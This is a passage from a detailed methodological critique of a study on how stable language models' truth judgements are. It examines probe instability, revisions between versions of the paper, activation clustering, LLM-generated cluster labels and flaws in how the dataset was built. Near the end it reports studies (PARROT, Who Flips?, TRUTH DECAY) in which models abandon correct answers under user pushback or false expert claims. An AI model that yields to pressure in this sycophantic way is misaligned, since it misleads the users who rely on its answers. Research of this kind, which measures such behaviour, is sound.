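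A different probe gives a very different picture. The Mass-Mean probe, from Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, averages the activations of the true statements, averages those of the others, and uses the difference between the two averages as its "truth direction". It can also adjust for how the activations vary together. With this probe, the share of judgements lost is much higher:

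| Relabelled as true | Cities | Medical | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic (TF) | 8.8% | 5.7% | 13.3% |
| Synthetic (Fi) | 8.0% | 8.2% | 20.4% |
| Fictional | 6.0% | 4.7% | 11.9% |
| Fictional (T) | 1.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% |
| Noise | 40.0% | 53.5% | 78.9% |

A few extreme scores can shift an average. As a simplified example, suppose true statements score 2 on average and the others −2, with the boundary halfway between them at 0. If some statements that score 8 are then relabeled "true" and make up a sixth of the true group, the group's average rises to 3 and the boundary moves to 0.5. A true statement that scores 0.3 is now on the wrong side, although its own activations have not changed.

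Dies and colleagues treat the high rates as an artefact of the probe, and the Noise figures support this. Adding random numbers to a classifier's training data can't make a model lose four-fifths of its beliefs about words. The Noise figures also weaken the Mass-Mean evidence for the familiarity explanation, which is that both kinds of Synthetic statements cause more losses than Fictional ones in every domain. If the probe is too unstable to show how many beliefs a model has lost, it's also a poor guide to which statements affect the model most.

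### What changed between versions of the paper

Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) first posted their paper on 24 November 2025, with much stronger claims about the probe, and revised it on 8 December. The December version, *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, covered 16 models. Its abstract reports that relabelling unfamiliar statements flipped up to 40% of truth judgements, with word definitions as an example of a fragile domain, while relabelling familiar fictional statements flipped at most 8.2%.

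The later 16-model version, which added the behavioural test, breaks the figure for words down. The probe lost 32.7% of the true statements and gained 7.9%, which together make about 40%. But 32.7% is a share of all the true statements. As a share of those the probe had classified as true at baseline, the loss was 47%. The current version, with 21 models, puts it at 5%:

| Judgements lost by the main probe | 16 models | 21 models |
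|---|---|---|
| Cities, Synthetic (TF) | 213 of 9,366 (2.3%) | 97 of 12,391 (0.8%) |
| Cities, Fictional | 40 of 9,366 (0.4%) | 271 of 12,391 (2.2%) |
| Medical, Synthetic (TF) | 460 of 7,873 (5.8%) | 384 of 12,679 (3.0%) |
| Medical, Fictional | 65 of 7,873 (0.8%) | 237 of 12,679 (1.9%) |
| Words, Synthetic (TF) | 3,233 of 6,915 (46.8%) | 522 of 10,301 (5.1%) |
| Words, Fictional | 408 of 6,915 (5.9%) | 528 of 10,301 (5.1%) |

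In the earlier figures, Synthetic statements caused the probe to lose many more judgements than Fictional statements did in all three domains. In the current figures, Fictional statements cause more losses for cities, Synthetic statements still cause more for medicine but by a smaller margin, and there is no difference for words.

The five added models can't explain why the number of lost judgements for words fell from 3,233 to 522, because including more models can only increase it. The probes, their training data or the test statements must also have changed. The baseline probe now recognises 82% of the true word statements, up from 70%, and 89% of the medical ones, up from 77%. A probe that separates true statements from the rest more cleanly has fewer borderline cases to lose, so better probes may account for much of the drop.

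The wording of the conclusion has also softened. The December abstract suggested that stability "stems more from epistemic familiarity than from linguistic form". The 16-model version that followed said familiarity "governs stability" in both activations and behaviour, while the current abstract says only that familiarity and stability are "systematically associated". The current wording is a fair reading of the newer numbers, but anyone who cites the 40% figure is citing a result that has mostly disappeared. The evidence for familiarity now comes almost entirely from the behavioural test.

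### Lost belief or a different answer

The behavioural test shows that models stop choosing "true", but they may still believe the statement. After 100 claims about places that don't exist, a model might expect another and pick "neither". People do something similar in a quiz when the last ten answers have all been "none of the above".

Language models may behave this way because true statements tend to appear together in their training text, as do false ones. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a single-layer toy model on text with this pattern. The model learned to distinguish true statements from false ones because this helped it predict the text. If large models learn the same regularity, a run of baseless claims would make them treat the next claim as baseless too. This is only a possible mechanism, since the toy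 model is far simpler than any in P-StaT.

The counts for cities and medicine fit this explanation well. A model that has become generally less willing to answer "true" should withdraw more statements and accept fewer new ones, and the models did both. After the Synthetic contexts, they newly accepted 15% of the city statements they had missed, compared with 30% after the Fictional ones. For medicine, they accepted 13% and 30%. Synthetic contexts also often produce fewer expansions than Fictional ones in the current version.

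The word definitions don't fit as well. Models newly accepted about as many statements after Synthetic contexts as after Fictional ones, and the total share they judged true fell only from 40% to 36%. For words, the context seems to have changed which statements the models accepted more than how many.

A general shift towards "neither" could also explain why Fictional contexts do less harm, even if familiarity plays no role. Quahog is invented, but Rhode Island is a real place, and a list that mentions real places may look more like a list of facts. The Fictional contexts differ from the Synthetic ones in mentioning real places, as well as in how familiar their names are.

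The probe can't show whether the 100 claims change the model's internal representation of a statement, because it reads each statement without the claims before it. Its small changes are what we would expect if the model's beliefs stayed in place and only its answers changed, but they don't establish this. The withdrawal rates of one half and a few percent come from different interventions, so the gap between them would exist even if the context had thoroughly changed the model's beliefs.

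Other work suggests that context does change these representations. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma compared the directions that represent truth in four models with and without added context. The two directions were almost unrelated in early layers but closer in the middle layers, roughly where most of the P-StaT probes take their readings (layer 18 of 32 for Llama 3.1 8B). A probe trained on statements without context might therefore still work on the same statements in context, at least in those layers.

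Researchers could then run a better experiment by training the probe on isolated statements, freezing it, and applying it to the same statements after the invented claims. If its output stayed the same while the model switched to "neither", the model would have changed its answer without losing the belief. *Not One Belief* ran a similar test with user pushback and found that the frozen probe's output changed along with the answer, so there is no reason to assume that the internal state would stay the same here.

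Even then, the probe might be responding to surface clues in the wording, a weakness of linear probes that Damirchi, Imezadelajara and colleagues also describe in *Truth as a Trajectory*. The fixed templates in P-StaT remove some of these clues by giving true and false statements the same sentence structure, but clues in the names remain.

An easier test would check whether the model also stops calling false statements false, as it should if the invented claims make it answer "neither" more often in general. P-StaT's withdrawal rate covers only true statements, so it can't separate a general change in how the model answers from a specific loss of confidence in true claims. Counting how many withdrawn statements became "neither" and how many became "false" would also help, since a model that merely followed the pattern of the list would be unlikely to answer "false".

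However, a general shift in answers may still be related to what a model knows. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu et al. (2026) scored facts by how consistently a model handled related questions, then added distracting context. Accuracy fell less on the high-scoring facts. If every statement needs a little more support before the model labels it true, the statements with the least support should be withdrawn first. Withdrawals could then reveal which facts the model knows only weakly, even if the invented claims gave it no information about those facts.

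## How retracted statements are clustered by content

If models withdraw the facts they know least well, the withdrawn statements should have something in common. To look for shared features, Dies and colleagues sorted withdrawn statements into groups and asked another language model to describe each group. This analysis, which they call exploratory, produced themes such as ambiguous names, rare words and technical terms. The method would probably produce themes from a random selection of statements too, so it can suggest reasons for withdrawal but can't confirm them.

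### From activations to themes

The researchers analysed each of the 63 combinations of model and domain separately. For each combination, they collected the true statements that the model withdrew under at least one condition. They then took the activations for these statements from the layer chosen in an earlier study for reading truth.

Clustering the raw activations would work badly because each layer produces thousands of numbers per token, and most points with that many coordinates are about equally far apart. Dies and colleagues therefore reduced the number of coordinates in two steps.

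The first step, principal component analysis (PCA), keeps only the directions in which the points differ most. If the points lay on a flat sheet of paper tilted in a room, PCA could describe each point with two numbers instead of three, but it could not do this without losing information if the sheet were curled.

UMAP (Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection) can handle curved shapes. It links each point to its nearest neighbours, then arranges the points in fewer dimensions by pulling linked points together and pushing the others apart. Neighbouring points mostly stay close together, but the distance between separate groups on the resulting map means little.

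HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm, then finds dense regions of points separated by sparser ones. The data can be pictured as a landscape under the sea, with higher ground where the points are more crowded. As the water level falls, peaks appear as islands, grow and merge. HDBSCAN keeps the islands that stay separate over a wide range of water levels as clusters and labels the points outside them as noise. The number of clusters doesn't have to be set in advance, and the clusters can have irregular shapes.

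For each cluster, the researchers also searched for similar statements that the model had kept. They rescaled the activations so that every coordinate had the same spread, then compared statements by cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between two vectors.

Claude Sonnet 4 received examples of the withdrawn statements, starting with those the model had withdrawn under the most conditions, along with the similar statements the model had kept. Claude wrote a short label for the cluster, described what its statements shared, contrasted the withdrawn statements with the kept ones, suggested a possible reason for the withdrawals, and noted any caveats. The researchers then merged similar labels by hand into 22 themes within the three domains and six broader themes across them.

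### Behavioural or probe withdrawals

Dies and colleagues don't specify whether the withdrawals they clustered came from P-StaT's behavioural test or its probe test, and the description of the pipeline fits both.

The probe and the behavioural test would give collections of very different sizes. For cities, the probe counts under all five conditions total 938 across 21 models, an average of at most 45 statements per model. In the earlier 16-model version of the behavioural test, models withdrew an average of about 225 city statements each after the Synthetic contexts alone. The clustering settings penalize clusters of only two statements, which would make more sense for the smaller collections, but this is only weak evidence that those were the ones used.

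If the clusters come from the probe, their themes describe a classifier's borderline cases. They would then add little to the evidence that unfamiliar contexts destabilise a model's judgements, because that evidence is mostly behavioural.

Statements withdrawn in the behavioural test can make up most of those a model judged correctly, so describing what they have in common would come close to describing the whole dataset. For cities, the median withdrawal rates are 0.51 and 0.53 after the Synthetic contexts and 0.27 and 0.17 after the Fictional ones. A model with these rates would withdraw 53% of its correct judgements at least once if the withdrawals overlapped as much as possible across the four contexts, and 86% if they were independent.

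The activations would also not match the event they are supposed to explain, because they apparently come from each statement read alone, while the model withdrew the statement after reading 100 others. The mismatch would matter most in early layers, where Adarsh and colleagues found that the truth directions with and without context were almost unrelated. The chosen layer is the eighth of 80 for word definitions in Qwen2.5 72B, and the 79th for cities in the chat version of the same model. Clusters from such different depths may not group statements by the same features.

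The collection also pools statements from different conditions. A statement is included whether the model withdrew it after claims about invented cities, after claims from *Family Guy* or, it seems, only in the Noise condition, so the themes can't show which kinds of statement are vulnerable to unfamiliar material in particular. Pooling also adds chance withdrawals. If a borderline statement has an independent 10% chance of being withdrawn under each of five conditions, it has a 41% chance of entering the collection.

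### How the settings are chosen

All three algorithms have settings, such as how many neighbours UMAP considers and how small a cluster may be. Dies and colleagues tried many combinations and chose among them mainly with the silhouette, a measure of how compact and well separated clusters are. For a single statement:

silhouette = (b − a) ÷ max(a, b)

Here a is a statement's average distance to the other statements in its cluster, and b is its average distance to the statements in the nearest other cluster. A statement with a = 2 and b = 5 has a silhouette of (5 − 2) ÷ 5 = 0.6. A value near 1 means the statement fits its cluster well, and a negative value means it is closer to another cluster. The silhouette of the whole clustering is the average over all the statements.

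The researchers then subtracted a charge for noise and two possible penalties:

score = silhouette − 0.25 × noise share − 0.10 (if any cluster has fewer than three statements) − 0.05 (if there are fewer than three clusters)

| Setting | Silhouette | Noise | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 40% | none | 0.500 |
| B | 0.55 | 10% | none | 0.525 |
| B, but with only two clusters | 0.55 | 10% | 0.05 | 0.475 |
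| B, but with a two-statement cluster | 0.55 | 10% | 0.10 | 0.425 |

Setting B beats setting A because it puts many more statements into clusters, which makes up for its slightly lower silhouette score. But a single cluster of two statements would reverse the result.

The score doesn't depend on which statements the model withdrew or how often, so the researchers couldn't have unknowingly tuned the clusters towards a preferred explanation. The penalty for noise is rather low, though. If the silhouette covers only the statements inside clusters, as is common, a setting can improve it by discarding statements that fit poorly. A setting with a silhouette of 0.45 and no noise scores 0.45, while one that discards half the statements as noise to reach a silhouette of 0.60 scores 0.475.

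The silhouette score is also a poor fit for HDBSCAN. Dies and colleagues chose HDBSCAN partly because it allows irregularly shaped clusters, but the silhouette score is higher for compact, round ones. Two long, curved clusters can be clearly separate and still score badly, because statements at opposite ends of the same cluster are far apart.

A bigger problem is that the procedure always selects the best setting, even if the best is poor, and the penalty for having fewer than three clusters pushes it towards finding several. The researchers report neither the winning scores nor the share of statements left as noise. A simple control would be to run the same search on an equally large random sample of kept statements. If those cluster just as well, the clustering is not specific to withdrawn statements.

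### Whether the clusters would survive another run

UMAP makes random choices as it arranges the points, so two runs on the same activations can give different maps. It can also split one continuous group into several, which HDBSCAN may then treat as separate clusters. HDBSCAN adds little randomness, but its results can change considerably with the minimum cluster size.

Dies and colleagues published their random seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices, so others can reproduce the same map. This doesn't show whether a different seed would produce the same themes. They tested whether their withdrawal rates were stable by varying the layer and the context length, but they report no similar test for the clusters.

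Single-cell researchers have faced the same problem because they often use UMAP to sort cells into types. The R Observatory lists a software package, scStability, that runs UMAP many times and measures the agreement between the maps with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation. It also clusters the data repeatedly and compares each pair of groupings by normalised mutual information, which is 1 when two groupings match exactly and 0 when one gives no information about the other. The package uses clustering algorithms other than HDBSCAN, but the comparison would work with any algorithm that assigns points to groups.

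Varying the data is a harder test than varying the seed. Patterson-Cross, Levin and Menon (2020), in *Guided selection of single cell clustering parameters through sub-sampling cluster robustness metrics*, choose settings by how well the clusters hold up when they analyze only part of the data. For P-StaT, one could cluster a random 80% of the withdrawn statements 100 times and count how often two statements from the same original cluster are grouped together again. About 64 of the 100 runs would include both statements. If 60 of those runs group them together, the cluster is probably real, but if only 25 do, the label describes an accident of the sample. This matters especially for small collections, where removing a few statements can eliminate a whole cluster.

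A stable cluster can still group statements by something unimportant. Damirchi and colleagues report that surface clues mislead linear probes, and those clues could easily shape clusters of the same activations. The word definitions use three sentence templates, each with a negated form, so an algorithm might find six stable clusters, one for each kind of sentence.

### What Claude's labels describe

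The labelling prompt instructs Claude to focus on the nouns rather than the sentence template. It lists "ambiguity, polysemy, technicality, concreteness, rarity, familiarity, or semantic domain" as features to consider. (Polysemy means that one word has several related meanings.) The most common themes are rare concepts, technical terms, borderline relationships and ambiguous names. All but borderline relationships are close to items on the list, so Claude may have found them partly because the prompt mentioned them.

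The prompt's instructions to include caveats and admit when a cluster has no clear pattern offer some protection. Some themes, such as medical claims that depend on a qualifier, also go beyond the list. But Claude was told which statements the model had withdrawn and had to propose a reason, and one can usually think of some reason why a group of statements might be difficult.

Telling Claude to ignore the template also makes it likely to miss negation. For example, the results include the pair Rajshahi and Sri Lanka. Rajshahi is in Bangladesh, so the true statement must have been that Rajshahi is *not* in Sri Lanka. The researchers classified the pair as one of the "plausible regional pairs", but the model may instead have had trouble with the word "not".

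The kept statements should help Claude avoid labels that apply to everything, and choosing similar ones makes the comparison fair. However, the researchers built the themes from the cluster labels, which describe what a cluster's statements share. Claude gave the contrast with the kept statements in a separate part of its answer. If a cluster's withdrawn statements and the nearest kept statements are all about bacteria, "technical terminology" is an accurate label for the cluster, but it can't explain why the model withdrew some statements and kept others.

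The counts also suggest problems with the merging by hand. A broad theme should appear in at least as many models as any narrower theme it includes. But Dies and colleagues count technical terminology in 12 of 21 models overall and in 18 for word definitions alone. Rare or obscure concepts appear in 15 models, while the narrower theme of rare or archaic vocabulary appears in 19. Qualifier-sensitive medical claims appear in 10, while near-correct treatments, which belong to that category, appear in 12. Dies and colleagues may have applied a stricter rule to the broad themes, but they don't describe one, and they don't report any measure of agreement between people merging the labels independently.

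Testing 21 models adds less evidence than it seems to, because they all received the same statements and many are base and chat versions of the same model. If the dataset contains many obscure words, they will appear among the withdrawn statements of nearly every model.

**Testing the labeller.** Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg (2024), in *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, warn that small changes to a prompt can alter how a language model annotates text. A slide presentation of the method, *Prompt Stability Scoring*, compares running the same prompt again to asking one human coder to repeat a job, and running a similar prompt to asking a second coder. Researchers annotate the same data many times with one prompt, then with several variants of it and at different temperatures (settings for how random the output is). They measure agreement with Krippendorff's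 alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

If annotations disagree in 10% of comparisons and chance would produce 40%, alpha is 0.75. Researchers would have to sort Claude's free-text labels into fixed categories before calculating alpha for them. They could then remove the suggested features from the prompt, or replace them with others such as sentence length, politics and geography, and check whether ambiguity and rarity still appear in the labels.

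High agreement would only show that Claude gives consistent labels. To test whether the labels have anything to do with withdrawal, the researchers could give Claude clusters of kept statements and present them as withdrawn. If Claude found ambiguity and rarity just as often in these clusters, the original labels would not be evidence about withdrawal.

### The missing base-rate check

To find out whether a theme is linked to withdrawal, researchers need to divide its share among the withdrawn statements by its share among the kept ones. Suppose a model initially judges 600 true statements true and later withdraws 200 of them, and 60 of the 200 contain technical terms. Whether that is a lot depends on the other 400:

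| | No link | Strong link |
|---|---|---|
| Technical statements among the 200 withdrawn | 60 (30%) | 60 (30%) |
| Technical statements among the 400 kept | 120 (30%) | 40 (10%) |
| Ratio of the two shares | 1 | 3 |
| Withdrawal rate for technical statements | 60 of 180 (33%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |
| Withdrawal rate for all others | 140 of 420 (33%) | 140 of 500 (28%) |

Dies and colleagues clustered only the withdrawn statements, so their clusters could look the same in both cases. The kept statements shown to Claude don't solve this, because the researchers chose them for their similarity to the withdrawn ones, so they aren't a representative sample. The paper concludes that instability is concentrated in identifiable regions of meaning, but supporting that conclusion requires the last two rows of the table, which the study doesn't provide for any theme.

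The comparison should include only statements that the model judged true at baseline, because a model can't withdraw a judgement it never made. This could make a large difference for obscure subjects. If a model judges few obscure statements true at baseline, it can withdraw only those few, so obscure statements may be rare among the withdrawn ones even if the model's judgements about them are very unstable.

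Whoever labels statements as technical should not know which ones the model withdrew. Small samples also make the comparison unreliable. If six of 20 withdrawn statements are technical and three of 20 kept ones are, the technical share is twice as high among the withdrawn statements, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 45% of the time.

A better design would cluster all 600 statements, regardless of whether the model later withdrew them, and then calculate the withdrawal rate in each cluster. If withdrawals are unrelated to content, most clusters should have a rate close to the overall 33%. A cluster of statements about chemical terms with 30 of 40 withdrawn would stand out, and so would a cluster about equally obscure terms with none withdrawn.

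### Text embeddings and written summaries

Researchers could also cluster the statements using a separate embedding model instead of the tested model's activations. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. All 21 models could then share one set of clusters, which would make it easy to compare their withdrawal rates on topics such as drugs or small towns.

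A drawback of embeddings is that they reflect how the embedding model represents the texts. If Llama confuses two drugs because their names begin with the same letters, the drugs might be close together in Llama's activations but far apart in a good embedding. Embeddings are better for comparing subjects across models, while activations may be more useful for explaining a particular model's mistakes.

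Whole conversations need preparation before clustering because they can cover several subjects and include a lot of irrelevant detail. Clio, a system Anthropic introduced in 2024 to study how people use Claude, first has a language model summarise each conversation. It then embeds the summaries and groups them with k-means, which assigns each one to the nearest of a fixed number of centres. A language model names each group after reading examples from inside it and similar ones from outside, much as Claude did for Dies and colleagues, and arranges the groups into a hierarchy. Unlike HDBSCAN, k-means has no noise category, so it assigns even unusual conversations to a group.

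More recent work rewrites the text in smaller units. Lequeu, Labat and colleagues (2026), in *The GDN-CC Dataset*, split comments from the Grand Débat National, a 2019 French public consultation, into separate points and rewrote each point so that a reader could understand it without the rest of the comment. Across 1,231 comments, the average was nearly two points per comment, and one comment contained 11. Clustering the rewritten points produced better groups than clustering the original comments.

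Rewriting retractions to include the earlier claim would help with clustering, since "Actually, she's from Chicago" is no use to a clustering algorithm on its own. But the rewriting also gives all the texts a similar style, which would erase any effect of the original wording. A study of retractions should therefore keep both the original and rewritten sentences.

### Clustering retractions in real transcripts

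In P-StaT, the researchers know every statement in advance and know that it is true. With transcripts of real conversations, researchers must first find the statements and check whether they are true, so most of the work comes before the clustering.

A search for "wait" or "actually" would miss many retractions and catch many sentences that retract nothing. A language model can judge each reply instead, as in Yang and Jia's experiments, but false alarms are a serious problem when retractions are rare. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 replies contain a retraction. A detector that finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the other replies would return 900 real retractions and 1,980 false ones. More than two-thirds of the flagged replies would contain no retraction, and the largest clusters might show only which kinds of replies the detector wrongly flags. People should check samples of both flagged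 and unflagged replies before interpreting the clusters.

The next step is to find the statement the model took back and write it as a complete claim, such as "Hillary Clinton was born in New York City." Even people may disagree about where a claim begins and ends. When Lequeu and colleagues compared how their annotators divided the same comments, agreement was 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1 if half the words had to overlap, but only 0.42 if the boundaries had to match exactly. Researchers should probably score extraction by overlap and meaning. They should also record whether the retraction followed a challenge from the user.

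If 200 users paste in the same homework question, the model may retract the same claim 200 times. HDBSCAN would then find a very dense cluster that represents a single claim. Lequeu and colleagues removed duplicate comments before their analysis. An analysis of retractions should also remove near-duplicates but record how often each claim occurred, because frequency matters for deciding which problems to fix.

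The researchers also need a comparison group of statements that the model did not retract, extracted in the same way. In real transcripts, they have to check which statements in both groups were true. Models make more mistakes on obscure subjects, so obscure claims should be common among retractions even if obscurity doesn't affect whether a model admits a mistake. If 40% of retracted false claims are obscure, compared with 20% of all the claims the model kept, the ratio is 2. But if 40% of the false claims it kept are also obscure, the ratio among false claims is 1, and obscurity explains the errors but not the retractions.

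Any large enough collection of text contains some patterns by chance, and a labeller that reads the examples before naming the pattern will find them. The researchers should therefore set aside half of the conversations before clustering, keeping each user's conversations together. They can use the other half to find themes and define each one, such as "the claim uses a specialist term that also has a common name". Raters who don't know which claims the model retracted then apply these definitions to the half that was set aside. A theme that still has a ratio well above 1 there is probably linked to retraction.

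A split of P-StaT would have to keep all statements about the same city, drug or word in the same half, because the dataset contains both positive and negated sentences. Otherwise a theme could pass the test just because the same names appear in both halves.

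## Themes that recur among retracted statements

Dies and colleagues merged Claude's labels for clusters of withdrawn statements into six broad themes. The most widespread theme, rare or obscure concepts, appears in 15 of 21 models. Examples include "nard", an aromatic ointment, and "ptomaine", an old name for substances that people once blamed for food poisoning. Technical terminology (for example, that pseudomonas is a genus of bacteria) and borderline relationships (for example, "A violin is a string") each appear in 12 models.

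Ambiguous referents, such as Lima (a city in Ohio as well as the capital of Peru), appear among the retracted statements of ten models. Medical claims that depend on a qualifier (morphine for colic) also appear in ten, and geopolitical ambiguity (Dededo Village in Guam, a US territory) appears in six.

An appendix divides the six themes into 22 finer ones. The numbers in brackets are the models that showed each theme.

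| Broad theme | Cities | Medicine | Word definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare or obscure concepts (15) | Unfamiliar places (6), names with an un-English spelling (4) | Rare conditions (8) | Rare or archaic words (19) |
| Technical terminology (12) | – | Experimental drugs (7) | Technical terms (18) |
| Borderline relationships (12) | Plausible regional pairs (6), names that don't look like places (4) | Supplements (6), treatment or side effect (4) | Near-synonyms (6), broad or unusual categories (5), metaphorical categories (5), competing valid categories (4) |
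| Ambiguous referents (10) | Ambiguous city names (7), ambiguous US locations (3) | – | Ambiguous proper names (10), politically sensitive categories (5) |
| Claims that need a qualifier (10) | – | Near-correct treatments (12), broad or specific conditions (9), treatments for particular infections (5) | – |
| Geopolitical ambiguity (6) | Geopolitical ambiguity (6) | – | – |

Only two themes, rare concepts and borderline relationships, appear in all three domains. The grouping is sometimes arbitrary. For example, the statement that the Taliban is a religious movement falls under ambiguous referents, although its more specific theme is political sensitivity. Székesfehérvár counts as a rare concept because its name looks unusual in English, but it is one of Hungary's larger cities.

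### Counts that don't add up

In the table, three broad themes (rare concepts, technical terminology and claims that need a qualifier) each appear in fewer models than one of their own finer themes. The paper doesn't explain why.

A rule that counts a model only if it shows a theme in at least two domains can't explain the totals for three of the themes. Technical terminology would have a total of at most seven, because only seven models show it in medicine. The qualifier and geopolitical themes would have totals of zero, because each appears in a single domain.

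The broad counts might also come from the earlier version of the study, which covered 16 models. All six broad counts are below 16, while two of the finer counts are above it. But leaving out five models can lower a count by at most five, and the gap for technical terms is six, so the clusters would also have to have changed between versions. This is possible because the probe results changed a lot.

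If a broad theme includes every model that shows any of its finer themes, rare concepts appear in at least 19 models, technical terms in at least 18 and the qualifier theme in at least 12. Rare concepts would still come first, but technical terms would no longer tie with borderline relationships. These numbers count models, not statements, so a theme could appear in 19 models and still describe only a few withdrawn statements in each.

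### Why the domains differ

The themes in each domain depend heavily on how the statements were constructed. The true statements in P-StaT come from *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025), which built them from three databases and treated rare names differently in each.

The 1,400 cities all have at least 30,000 inhabitants; 700 are the largest, and the rest were chosen at random from those remaining. Medical statements were removed if the name of the drug or the condition never appeared in several large collections of text. The words are nouns from a random tenth of a dictionary and were not filtered by how common they were.

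Rare places are a theme for six models, rare conditions for eight and rare words for 19. The filters alone could produce this pattern, even if models withdrew statements about rare and common things at the same rate. A dictionary sample contains many rare words like "nard", so almost any group of withdrawn statements about words will include some.

The ambiguous names arise from how the city database was built. When several countries have a city of the same name, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad include a true statement for each, so Lima can be correctly placed in both Peru and the United States. The example in P-StaT also gives the state ("the United States, OH"), so it is not ambiguous to a reader who knows that Ohio has a Lima. A model that has learned only about the Peruvian capital may well reject it. This theme mixes ambiguity with obscurity, because the less famous of two places usually causes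 the problem.

**Lost qualifiers.** The medical statements come from DrugBank, a database that describes each drug's uses in ordinary sentences. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad kept the first sentence of each description and ran two programs on it to find disease names. They put each name that both programs marked into the template "[drug] is indicated for the treatment of [disease]".

No step checked what the sentence said about the disease. According to its entry, for instance, lepirudin prevents clotting in adults with certain heart conditions. The two programs gave different names for the condition, so it didn't enter the dataset. If the names had matched, the template would have turned this into a claim that lepirudin treats the condition, without mentioning clotting or adults.

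This procedure could explain much of the qualifier theme. "Doxycycline is indicated for the treatment of bacterial infections" is true of some infections but not others, and it omits which ones. A model may hesitate over the unqualified statement even when it has good knowledge of the subject.

### Statements that were doubtful from the start

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tried to choose simple statements whose truth doesn't depend on context, but several of the withdrawn examples do depend on it. "A violin is a string" is true only if "string" means a stringed instrument, as in the string section of an orchestra, and is false in the everyday sense. The dictionary lists a word's meanings separately, but the template doesn't show which one is intended.

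The same thing happened to "marksman" and "shot", which Dies and colleagues list as a metaphorical category. "Shot" is an ordinary word for a person who shoots, as in "she's a good shot", so the statement is literal but hard to read correctly without more context. Another example is the statement that Johnson is a lexicographer, which is presumably about Samuel Johnson, who wrote a famous dictionary. It is false of nearly everyone else with that surname.

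In medicine, "indicated" normally means that a drug is an established treatment for a condition. The dataset counts "PR-104 is indicated for the treatment of tumors" as true, although researchers have only tried this experimental drug on tumours. XL999 and ABT-888, the examples in P-StaT, are experimental drugs too. If a model first accepts such a claim and later answers "neither", its second answer is arguably better, but P-StaT counts the change as a loss of a true belief.

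Nobody has published an error rate for these statements, so it is unclear how many of the withdrawals involve doubtful ones. Doubtful statements would help explain why, at baseline, models in the 16-model version accepted fewer of the true statements about medicine and words than of those about cities. They would explain less of the difference between the Synthetic and Fictional contexts, because the models judged the same statements after both.

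A statement can be worded oddly even when the fact is clear. Dededo is in Guam whether or not one regards Guam as a country, so politics shouldn't affect the answer. But the template puts "The city of" before any name that doesn't include the word "City", so the model's input contained "The city of Dededo Village", which calls a village a city. That wording could have contributed to the retraction as much as Guam's status did.

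### Negated statements

About half of the true statements in each domain contain the word "not". The tables of themes hide this because they shorten every statement to a pair of names. For cities, readers can still tell which true statements are negated, because a true statement that names the wrong country must say that the city is not there, as with Rajshahi and Sri Lanka.

Only one of the nine city pairs in the examples has the wrong country. If models withdrew positive and negated statements equally often, about half of the pairs should have the wrong country. Models may withdraw negated statements less often than positive ones. But Dies and colleagues chose the examples as illustrations and had told Claude to focus on the nouns, so negated statements could be common in the clusters but rare in the tables.

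Some of the medical examples also look negated. Ponatinib is a leukaemia drug that can damage the arteries, so the true statement must be that it is *not* indicated for coronary artery disease. Claude's label for this group, "treatment vs. side-effect", is a reasonable guess about why a model might confuse the two. The "near-correct treatments" are harder to interpret. If a treatment is only nearly correct, the true statement about it should be negated.

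Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad made wrong pairs by matching each drug with a disease that shared no words with the diseases on its correct list. This check could have let through "Morphine is not indicated for the treatment of colic" as a true statement, because "colic" and "pain" share no words. The statement is at best debatable, since colic is a type of pain and morphine is a painkiller.

A model needs much less knowledge to accept a negated statement than an affirmative one. Most cities aren't in Sri Lanka, so a model that has never seen the name Rajshahi would usually be right to say that it isn't there. If the model later retracts that judgement, it may not have lost any knowledge about Rajshahi, since it may never have had any. Reporting the share of negated statements in each theme would show how far this affects the results.

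### Which subjects change in other experiments

*Who Flips?* allows a rough comparison because it sorts answer changes by school subject. When faced with counterarguments, models changed 20.9% of their answers in elementary mathematics and 80.8% in moral disputes. Nine of the ten most stable subjects were in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Answers in the humanities, social sciences and health changed more often. The paper suggests that a plausible case against an answer is easier to make when the question leaves room for interpretation.

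Celebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni (2025), in *PARROT*, found a similar contrast by a different method. They gave 22 models two versions of 1,302 multiple-choice questions, in separate runs. The second version ended with a false claim from a supposed expert, such as a physician who is confident that option B is correct. Models chose the expert's wrong answer 94% of the time in international law, compared with 43% in elementary mathematics.

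The 94% figure probably describes one or more of the weaker models, such as GPT-4, which chose the expert's answer on 80% of all questions. It is unlikely to be an average over all the models, because GPT-5 chose the expert's answer on only 4% of all questions, and GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on no more than 11%. The differences between subjects are probably much smaller in models that rarely give in.

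A third study, *TRUTH DECAY* (2025), put Claude under pressure over several turns, and Claude's accuracy fell more in philosophy than in mathematics. Mathematics was relatively stable in all three studies, but their results aren't fully independent, because all the questions come from MMLU or its harder successor, MMLU-Pro.

Retraction rates may differ between subjects partly because models get more first answers wrong in some subjects than in others. In *TRUTH DECAY*, models changed up to 50% of their wrong answers by the fourth turn, but only about 10% of their right ones. If these rates held in every subject, a model would change 14% of its answers in a subject where it started with 90% right, and 30% in a subject where it started with 50% right. The second subject would look about twice as unstable, even if its questions were no more open to interpretation.

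International law is a counterexample, because the models answered 85% of those questions correctly without the expert's claim. For the two percentages to be consistent, the models must have answered at least 79% of the questions correctly without the claim and given the expert's wrong answer with it. Celebi and colleagues may be right that models give in most where they are least certain, but an accuracy of 85% doesn't suggest much uncertainty.

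The theme of borderline relationships matches P-StaT best. It appears in all three of P-StaT's domains, and the subjects with the most answer changes also tend to have answers that depend on interpretation. The match is loose, though, because a question about moral philosophy has little in common with the claim that a violin is a string.

Medical statements also recur among those that models retract. Medicine had the highest withdrawal rates in the 16-model version of P-StaT, and health was among the less stable areas in *Who Flips?*. Gemini 3 Flash Preview gave in to users far more often on pathology images than on another set of images. None of these results shows that missing qualifiers are the reason medical answers are less stable.

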